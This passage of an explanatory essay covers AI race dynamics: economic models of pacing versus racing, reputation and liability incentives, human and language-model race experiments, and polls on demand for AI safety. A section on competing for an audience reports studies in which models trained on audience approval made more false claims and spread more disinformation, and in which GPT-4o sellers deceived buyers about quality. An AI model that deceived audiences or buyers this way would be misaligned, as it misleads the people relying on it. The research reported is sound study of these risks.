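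The middle range resembles the coordination game described earlier. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, two tied firms end up about 16% better off if they pace together than if they race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. That loss is small, but it is enough to deter a firm that is sure its rival will race.

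Firms can sustain pacing in at least two ways. Both can pace until either one starts racing, and then race forever, so that the threat of a race deters them. Or the leader can wait at the threshold while the follower races to catch up, after which they advance together. The second arrangement requires the leader to give up its lead, which would be hard for a company that believes the world is safer with it in front.

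Timing also matters because existing models remain dangerous during a pause. Firms far above the threshold may therefore keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started at it. Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive because firms give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the invented example, the cutoffs fall from 10% and 30% to 4% and 12%.

The model makes cooperation look easier than it probably is. It has only two firms, and both know exactly where the threshold lies and see immediately when either crosses it, while real companies disagree about how dangerous their models are. On the other hand, the danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so restraint by the firm that is behind achieves nothing unless the leader responds. Gan's model is more favorable to unilateral restraint in this respect, because every company adds its own share of the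 danger.

### Why hidden progress undermines pacing

AI companies use their strongest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming a fixed lag before a firm's progress earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to its rival. A firm that abandons restraint can therefore race unseen for the whole lag. Once the rival notices, it can race too, but its speed is capped, so it never catches up. The longer the lag, the larger the lead and the stronger the temptation to race.

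Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, and above the upper one it can last at any lag. Between the two, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. If firms in the invented example discount future profits at 25% a year, the longest workable lag is about eight months when the yearly risk is 12%, 20 months when it is 15%, and more than three and a half years when it is 20%. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is only just large enough to justify pacing. When the lag exceeds the limit, both firms would rather pace but neither can count on the other to do so, which is the trap AI companies say they are in.

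A firm can then gain by giving up some secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an outside evaluator in a company to follow its internal research, such as METR, which assesses the risks of frontier models. If the evaluator reports progress promptly, a rival can respond before a cheating firm has built much of a lead. This is a much lighter measure than a legal speed limit because the firms still decide how fast to go.

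### Releasing first or letting a rival try

Choi and colleagues study the release of AI systems instead of research. In their model, two firms each have a new AI system that is unsafe with some probability. A firm can release its system in the first period, which reveals whether it is safe, and withdraw it in the second if it is unsafe. Or it can spend the first period on tests, which detect an unsafe system with some probability and never raise a false alarm. If one firm releases a safe system first and the other follows, the first keeps more than half the market.

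The payoffs below come from applying their formulas to one invented case. A safe system with no competitors earns 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs its maker 1. Each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, tests always detect an unsafe system, and the first mover keeps 80% of the market.

| Payoff to a firm that | Both systems share the same flaw or neither has one | The systems' flaws are independent |
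|---|---|---|
| Waits, as its rival does | 0.225 | 0.349 |
| Releases, as its rival does | 0.175 | 0.299 |
| Releases alone | 0.260 | 0.310 |
| Waits while its rival releases | 0.090 | 0.288 |

In both columns, the firms do best if they both wait. But when their systems have the same flaws, each firm gains by releasing early whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When the flaws are independent, a firm wants to release early only if its rival does. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and reassurance about the rival's plans could stop it.

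Similarity between the firms' systems makes the race worse. If the systems share the same flaws, a firm with a safe system always faces a rival whose system is also safe, so the first mover's larger market share becomes more valuable. If the flaws are independent, the rival's system may fail and leave the whole market to the firm that waited. This matters for AI because companies build their models with much the same methods.

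When tests are poor and the systems are alike, the opposite problem arises, and firms wait for a rival to go first. As the probability of an unsafe system rises, the typical problem changes from premature release to too little release. Eventually the risk is so high that no firm would release early even if the firms decided together.

Too little release reduces the firms' profits, but it doesn't necessarily harm anyone else. Choi and colleagues find that neither firm should release in the first period when the harm to society is very large and the two periods count equally. In that case, a company that holds back out of self-interest, to learn from a rival's mistakes, is also doing what the public would want. However, their model assumes that withdrawing a system ends the harm, which would not be true of a system that had escaped human control.

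### Five conditions and what can change them

The research paper behind OpenAI's 2019 post puts the conditions for cooperation into a general formula. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, write *a* for a company's payoff when both cooperate on safety, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when only its rival cooperates, and *d* when neither does. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

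*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

The five conditions from the first section each tip this comparison towards cooperation, and OpenAI illustrates several of them from other industries:

- High trust, a larger *p*. Companies can publish what they spend on safety or develop tests together.
- Shared upside, a larger *a*. Airlines as a whole earn more because governments are vigilant about safety.
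- Low exposure, a larger *b*. Electronics makers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a firm that kept using it could not hurt the others there.
- Low advantage, a smaller *c*. A company that departs from the USB standard makes a plug that fits almost nothing.
- Shared downside, a smaller *d*. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up and paid for their own inspection body.

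The law can affect both *c* and *d*. Expected fines or damages would make restraint the better choice if they exceeded the extra gain from racing, even if they were less than the whole profit. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, that gain is always 1, so the expected penalty would have to be more than 1.

Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They find it most plausible that regulation, liability and customers already make safety failures expensive, and they expect all three pressures to be weaker for AI. They also concede that being first may not be worth much, since a later company can copy the leader's research and see what customers want. If so, a company loses less by holding back than "race or fail" implies.

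### When customers pay for safety

Customers reward a safer product if they would suffer the harm themselves, can tell which product is safer, and can switch to it. Car brakes meet all three conditions because the driver would suffer in a crash, could discover a fault on a test drive, and could go to another dealer.

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose half the AI models on sale are safe and worth $100 to a buyer, and half are unsafe and worth $60. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $80, the average. If a safe model costs $90 to supply, its makers withdraw, buyers realise that only unsafe models remain, and the price falls to $60. Buyers would have paid up to $100 for a model they knew was safe, but its makers had no way to prove that it was.

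Reputation can solve this problem if a company has enough future business to lose. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) shows that a seller keeps its promises when the profits it would lose on later sales are worth more than the gain from cheating. The price therefore has to include a premium above cost. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), this premium also repays the seller for building its reputation.

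The sooner buyers notice that a company has cut safety work, the smaller the profit margin needed to make restraint pay. Suppose the cuts save $10 per customer each year and the interest rate is 10%. If customers notice after one year and leave for good, a margin of $1 per customer a year is enough to deter the cuts, because $1 a year forever is worth $10. If they take five years to notice, the margin has to be about $6.10. Shapiro (1982) argues in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that this delay is why reputation works only imperfectly.

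For AI, the delay could be long. A company can skip precautions against a rare disaster for years before anything happens, and by then it may have replaced the model several times. Waiting for accidents is also a very poor way to learn about irreversible dangers. Askell and colleagues add that companies struggle to measure how safe their own models are, so even an honest seller may be unable to tell customers how safe a model is.

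Reputation affects a company's sales because customers can switch. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, finds that high-quality firms have more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But Choi and colleagues point out that AI agents that learn a user's habits make it harder to switch. A customer who has spent a year training an assistant may put up with a lapse that would make a new customer leave.

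More competition does not necessarily make restraint pay. It lets customers switch to another company, but it also reduces the profit margin a company would lose by cheating. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which reviews research on product safety, reports that reputation becomes less effective as the number of firms grows or their products become more alike. A price war between AI companies could therefore weaken the commercial case for safety even if no company were racing to build a better model.

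Competition can still push safety up where the seller bears the cost of accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers. Avoiding such accidents lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from the others, so each agency spends more on safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. With three agencies offering moderately similar services, each agency's benefit from lower accident costs is about 67% larger than the industry's, according to Tsoy's formulas. In Gan's model, the same incentive to take rivals' customers leads companies to race.

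But frontier companies are in the provider's position, and the provider may spend too little on safety. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it collects only part of the value when it bargains with them over fees. Tsoy also covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

### An invented example of restraint that pays

Suppose a firm earns $100 a year from each customer and is deciding whether to leave out a risky feature. If it did, the firm would lose 80 customers who want the feature and win 30 who prefer a safer product. The net loss of 50 customers would cost $5,000 a year. Leaving the feature out would also cut the yearly chance of an incident that does $400,000 of damage by 2 percentage points, which avoids an average of $8,000 in damage a year.

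| Share of the damage the firm pays | Saving to the firm | Cost of restraint | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $8,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 gain |
| A quarter | $2,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 loss |

Restraint pays when the firm bears all the damage, even though it loses customers. The firm breaks even if it bears 62.5% of the damage. If it bears only a quarter and other people bear the rest, restraint loses money, and the firm would have to win 60 cautious customers instead of 30 to break even.

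The $8,000 figure also depends on the danger disappearing when the firm drops the feature. If the 80 customers who leave get the same feature from a rival, much of the risk may remain. The firm avoids blame for an incident, but the people who would be hurt are hardly any safer. Restraint can therefore be profitable for a company while doing little for everyone else, whereas people usually worry that it would help others but be unprofitable.

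Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, raises the share of the damage that a firm bears. But the firm should not always pay for all of it because, as Choi and colleagues point out, a company also fails to capture all the good its product does. In their model, a safe system brings the company a profit of 1 and its users an extra benefit of *C*, while an unsafe one does damage *D*. The best liability is then *D*/(1 + *C*). If users gain three times as much as the company, the company should pay a quarter of the damage. A higher share would make it hold back products that are worth their risk.

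However, a company usually cannot pay for all the damage from the largest disasters. Suppose a precaution costs $5,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $400 million disaster by one in 5,000. It is worth $80,000 a year to society, 16 times its cost. But a firm with only $10 million to lose saves just $2,000 a year on average, less than the precaution costs, even if a court would hold it responsible for every dollar of damage. Askell and colleagues warn that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes for this reason. The review of insurance and liability also finds that, for products already on the market, greater liability sometimes has little or no effect on safety.

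### Safety for users and safety for everyone else

An AI company can sell a model that doesn't leak a client's files or delete its database, because the client would suffer the loss and has good reason to ask for proof. A safeguard that stops a stranger from using the model to design a weapon is much harder to sell, because honest customers get nothing extra from it and some lose when it blocks a legitimate question.

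A catastrophe could kill AI companies' customers along with everyone else. But one customer's choice of supplier barely changes the chance of a catastrophe, while that customer would bear the full disadvantage of a slower or weaker model. Each customer can reasonably want every AI company to be careful and still buy from the least careful one. Customers therefore face a collective action problem, as the companies do.

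Some measures protect both groups. Strong security keeps a model away from criminals and also guards the company's trade secrets, so the company has a private reason to pay for part of it. A business customer may also care about harm to outsiders if those outsiders can sue the customer or if the publicity would embarrass it, and the customer can then put pressure on the AI company.

When the people a product harms have no connection to its buyers, a company has to pay for precautions itself or ask for a rule requiring them. Askell and colleagues describe how Microsoft faced this choice over facial recognition in 2018. The software put at risk the privacy of the people on camera, who were not the ones buying it. A company that paid for safeguards might never recover the cost, so Microsoft called for a law that would make its competitors pay for them too.

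## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

The economic models assume that companies work out their best choice and make it. But in an experiment that simulated an AI race, volunteers responded more to their rival's last move than to the size of the danger. AI models playing the same game ranged from very cautious to reckless.

### A race for a two-pound prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired anonymous volunteers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, two Unsafe players earned 2 each, and when the choices differed, the Unsafe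 player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no setback, however often it had chosen Unsafe.

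The paper's formulas give these average earnings, in units, for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

At 10%, Unsafe earns a player more whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so competition does not leave them worse off than if both had chosen Safe. At 60% and 90%, players who must pick one option and stick to it are in a coordination game, where each does best by matching the rival.

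Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured with a separate choice among gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. Instead, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their taste for risk did not predict how often they did so. At 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 14p each, compared with £1.18 each for two who always chose Safe.

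The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk may not explain this, because the groups played months apart and differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the differences between the risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

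### Copying a rival

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In the fullest analyses, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round was associated with 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of a player choosing Unsafe (coefficients of 0.61 to 0.64). A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would have about a 65% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival did. But some pairs may have contained two reckless people, which would look like copying. When the researchers allowed for differences between pairs, the odds ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

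The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those in the lead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of past behaviour, because players can only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival.

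The players copied each other's restraint as well as each other's lack of it. If companies behaved the same way, one company's visible, unilateral restraint would make its rival's restraint more likely. However, the volunteers saw each other's moves after every round, while AI companies do much of their research in secret.

### Four strategies

To see whether copying could pay, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who tend to imitate whoever earns more. Each player follows one of four strategies:

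- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then repeats the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then repeats the rival's last move.

When success strongly influences which strategy players imitate, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60%, and Conditionally Safe at 90%.

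Always Safe does badly at every level because a rival can beat it with a single Unsafe move. A rival that plays Unsafe in the first of nine rounds and Safe after that wins by half a step. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, its chance of a setback is only 10%, and it can expect about 99 units instead of the 59 it would get from playing Safe throughout. In this game, a player that promises to hold back whatever its rivals do encourages them to edge ahead, and it can give them a reason not to by making its restraint depend on their behaviour.

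Conditionally Safe does well at 90% because it loses the race to a rival that always plays Unsafe. Against such a rival, it plays Safe once and Unsafe from then on, so it stays half a step behind throughout. It misses the prize but also avoids the setback, and it earns 16.6 units on average, compared with 6.8 if it played Unsafe from the start. Coming second would not offer this protection if an AI catastrophe hit everyone, as most of the economic models assume.

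The simulation also matches the volunteers' choices poorly unless the researchers add a lot of noise. When simulated players strongly imitate successful ones, they play Unsafe almost all the time at 10% and 60% and almost never at 90%, whereas the volunteers' rates were 64%, 56% and 56%. The simulation comes close to those rates only when success has little influence and players often switch strategy at random. It therefore shows that copying can be profitable, but not that the volunteers followed these strategies.

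### From volunteers to companies

Besides playing for small stakes, the volunteers were anonymous and played only one race, so exploiting a cautious rival could not damage a later relationship. They had no customers who might pay more for safety, no directors and no laws to obey. Because the researchers decided how much players lost by showing restraint, the experiment cannot show whether restraint costs a real company money.

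Also, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. It's hard to say how players would have behaved if outsiders had been at risk. People who care about strangers might have been more careful, while selfish players would have had less reason to hold back.

The experiment shows that a race can lead people with no particular taste for risk to take a lot of it. Replacing a company's leaders with more cautious people might therefore change less than one would hope. But no comparison group played without a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the higher pay for Unsafe moves.

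### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, with each model playing against a copy of itself. These are the shares of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
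| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

The models responded very differently to the danger. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is roughly what the payoffs favour. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time at every risk level. Two of the Gemini models always chose Unsafe at 10% and still did so more than half the time at 90%.

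Individual people also differed from each other much more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but it still played differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what a person would do next, but it was a poor predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's next choice.

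When the researchers' instructions described the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that asked one of these models for strategic advice could get opposite answers depending on which model it used and how it described itself. An executive who told the model that the company was bold might get bold advice and mistake it for an independent opinion. If rivals consulted the same model, they might all race or all hold back.

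Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies, but only with two OpenAI models:

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither AI model became steadily more reckless as the number of rivals grew, although several of the economic models would predict this. The result is a weak test of those economic models because each figure comes from only 30 races and adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round.

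These larger races also show why it is hard to interpret the link between position and risk-taking. When the executive was not described, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the executive was described as risk-seeking, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suggest that this reversal occurs because the copies that take the most risks tend to get ahead, not because leading makes them reckless.

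The models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It was correct 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% of the time when working out how a move changed the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. Most of the seven models in the main comparison are also small, cheap versions, and a company would probably ask a stronger one for advice on a major decision.

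### Models that compete for an audience

Competition can also affect how honest an AI product is. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to win over customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 audience members simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version and, in one variant, also on the audience's reasons. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims and other problems.

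The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training with the audience's reasons. For the last column, El and Zou repeated the experiment but described the audience by age, income and similar traits instead of by life story. That column gives the relative change, averaged over both models and both training methods.

| Problem | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Change with the other audience |
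|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% | +18% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% | 0% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% | +19% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% | +9% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% | −6% |

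The paper's most striking result is a 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, where the share of posts containing it went from 1.7% to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, that share fell by 29%. El and Zou had told the models to be truthful, but most problems still became more common with the first audience. Several of these increases disappeared with the second audience.

El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Dishonesty can explain little of this advantage, because training raised the share of that model's pitches with false claims by only 0.3 percentage points. Results from three checks of the untrained model differed by more than that, ranging from 1.8% to 2.5%.

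The training compared each draft only with another draft from the same model, so it involved no rival company. A monopolist that trained its model on customers' approval might get the same result. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a company rewards a model for pleasing an audience that cannot check the facts. Competition may give companies a stronger reason to do this, but El and Zou did not measure that. They also note that real users know things the simulated ones did not and may punish a model for making things up.

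The project also included a small example of other models replacing one that a company had restricted. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because it blocks training on election content. They could still run the task on Qwen and Llama, which anyone can download.

In later experiments, described in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-4o act as sellers and buyers in a market. Sellers knew the true quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. When ratings were the only check, sellers passed off poor goods as good ones. Deposits reduced this deception in another version, where a seller could back its claim with money that it lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim.

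The deposit reduces what sellers lose by being honest, even if other sellers are dishonest. Only truthful sellers can offer it without risk. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers, in which such deposits also raised honest sellers' profits. AI companies could use something similar for faults that customers can verify, such as lost data, but not easily for harm to outsiders.

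Sellers have much less to gain from honesty when buyers choose mainly on price. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), copies of GPT-5.1 sold expert services to other copies over several rounds. The sellers got away with widespread fraud because the buyers seemed to choose mostly on price. Without liability, markets in which buyers and sellers met only once broke down. People in comparable one-off experiments were generally much better at establishing cooperation, so human customers may discipline a dishonest company better than these results suggest.

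### Role-played races

Role-playing exercises add the governments and negotiations that the simple games leave out. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. Teams choose policies and research investments, sometimes in secret, and can all lose. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and four were held with groups from AI companies.

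In most sessions, the companies advanced faster than governments could respond. International agreements often emerged but were repeatedly hard to keep robust. These results are much less reliable than counts of players' choices. The organisers filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and the findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who also helped design the game and write the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, which means the companies' lead is partly a product of the rules.

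## What customers, staff and the public say they want

A company that holds back can stay competitive if enough customers will pay for its caution, or if enough good researchers prefer to work there. In 2025 and 2026, most Americans told pollsters that they wanted careful AI development. In choice experiments, users said they would pay for some safeguards, but those safeguards protected the users' own conversations rather than other people.

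### What users would pay for

In a choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, people choose repeatedly between invented options whose features vary at random. If one feature is the price, researchers can work out how much the other features are worth to people, even if those people could not have named a figure themselves.

In June 2026, Zou ran an experiment with 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants (*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, 2026). Each participant made six choices between two monthly plans, and could reject both. The plans differed in price, whether human reviewers read the user's conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

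A $1 rise in price made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan, while a promise that no human would read their conversations made them 11.6 points more likely. Dividing the second effect by the first implies that people valued that promise at about $11 a month.

| Feature | Value per month | Share of choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No human reads conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
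| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Price | | 38% |

Users valued privacy more for more sensitive tasks. They valued the promise of no human readers at $9.45 for the least sensitive tasks and $15.24 for the most sensitive.

These are large sums for a monthly subscription, but the plans all offered equally capable models. The experiment therefore can't show whether users would accept a weaker model in return for safety, which is what a company that slows its research asks of them. The promise users valued most could make other people less safe, because staff may need to read a user's conversations if the company suspects that user of planning an attack.

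Other consumer experiments also don't measure how much people would pay for a safeguard that protects outsiders, such as a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. Ash, Capozza and Galletta, in *Demand for Conversational AI*, asked 1,989 Americans about chatbots for five purposes, from office tasks to romance. Privacy affected demand, and making the chatbot free raised interest sharply. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered an experiment with about 5,000 people. The features they plan to vary include the provider, performance, access and monthly fee, but no safety feature.

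Trust may affect how many customers a company has more than how much each will pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee for AI agents that do tasks for them. Among those willing to pay, trust did not predict the amount. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work and $5 or less for everything else.

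Zou also asked users which providers they trusted. Of those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini, Google's assistant. Yet Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, but for only 41% of people who had heard of it and didn't use it. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to choose it. "Trustworthy" can also mean accurate or discreet, so the ranking is weak evidence that users reward Anthropic for caution about dangerous capabilities.

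Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a choice experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the US, and was not statistically significant in China. The choices were between laws instead of products, and no option cost respondents money or took away a product they used.

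### Polls on the pace of AI

Ordinary opinion polls often don't mention the downsides of slower AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey of 2,140 US adults by the polling centre AP-NORC in late September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Respondents could say "too quickly" without considering how a slower pace would affect anyone.

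Some pollsters mention a tradeoff in their questions. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a similar question that Gallup asked in 2025. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* cover two more such questions.

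| Poll | Respondents | Cautious answer | Opposing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | Require safety standards even if AI develops more slowly: 86% | Oppose this: 9% |
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop as fast as possible even with fewer rules: 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | US registered voters | Develop carefully to manage risks: 8 in 10 | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: 2 in 10 |
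| Axios Harris, 2025 | US public | Get AI right even if progress is slower: 77% | Advance rapidly despite possible errors: 23% |

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant losing the lead to China. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important for the US to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how respondents ranked that goal against safety.

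The percentages depend heavily on wording. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. In the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% of voters preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban when the alternative came with safeguards. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports 76% support for making companies prove their systems safe before release. These campaign groups have an interest in the result, but Gallup and Fox News found majorities just as large.

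Almost all these questions concern a common rule or what the whole industry should do, so the answers give a company little reason to expect that customers will reward it for slowing down alone. In the Gallup survey, 54% wanted the government to make rules for AI companies and 53% wanted the companies to write shared rules, but only 16% thought each company should be allowed to make its own. Customers face a collective action problem, so the same people may support a rule for everyone and still buy the most capable model.

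### Limits on what a model will do

People also support limits on the models themselves. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April 2026 survey of 1,082 US adult citizens, 76% said publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to give instructions for making weapons, and 7% said they should. A company that refuses such requests is unlikely to lose many customers over the principle.

In the same survey, 54% said AI tools should not be allowed to provide medical information, even if they stop short of a definitive diagnosis. But 30% had already asked AI for health advice, and another 22% would consider it. These may largely be different people. A company might therefore hesitate to remove the feature while its competitors kept it, because doing so could disappoint the half of the public who might use it, while many of those who approved would never have used it anyway.

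Even a popular limit can annoy customers when it blocks a harmless question. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. People's experience depended largely on how the model responded, and the user's motive for asking made almost no difference. Partial compliance worked best, so a company might reduce the commercial cost of a safeguard by giving general information and withholding only the dangerous details.

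### What business buyers want

Consumer surveys are a poor guide to what business customers want, because people who use an AI model at work often did not choose it. Zou found that an employer or school paid for 72% of users on paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot, compared with 21% for ChatGPT.

Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that some US companies use open models, mostly from China, to save money and to protect themselves from frontier companies that might become competitors. This is a journalist's account and gives no figures for how common either reason is. But it suggests that slowing down could be difficult for a frontier company, because some of its customers already accept a less advanced model if it is cheaper.

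A business that ranks "security" or "safety" highly in a survey may be thinking of its own files, trade secrets and legal liability. To find out whether businesses will pay to protect outsiders, researchers would have to ask them to weigh price and capability against protection from specific dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of control.

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that publishes surveys of business AI buyers, is an investor in Anthropic and benefits if Anthropic looks successful. Its findings about why businesses choose Anthropic therefore need support from a source with no stake in the company.

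### Whether caution attracts staff

Researchers are scarce, so a company that attracts them through caution could offset some of the disadvantage of restraint. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, which shows that such concerns can lead senior people to leave a company. But their departure also created another frontier company. In Gan's model, each added company makes the race more dangerous, so staff who leave in protest and start a rival can intensify the race they objected to.

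The other evidence that caution attracts staff comes largely from Anthropic. Amodei's story of recruits who chose Anthropic over rivals because of some responsible practice is plausible, but it covers only people who joined, and new employees have reason to give their chief executive a flattering explanation. The engineers Anthropic hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025 may have wanted safer development, but they could also have wanted shares in a fast-growing company, better colleagues or a particular research project.

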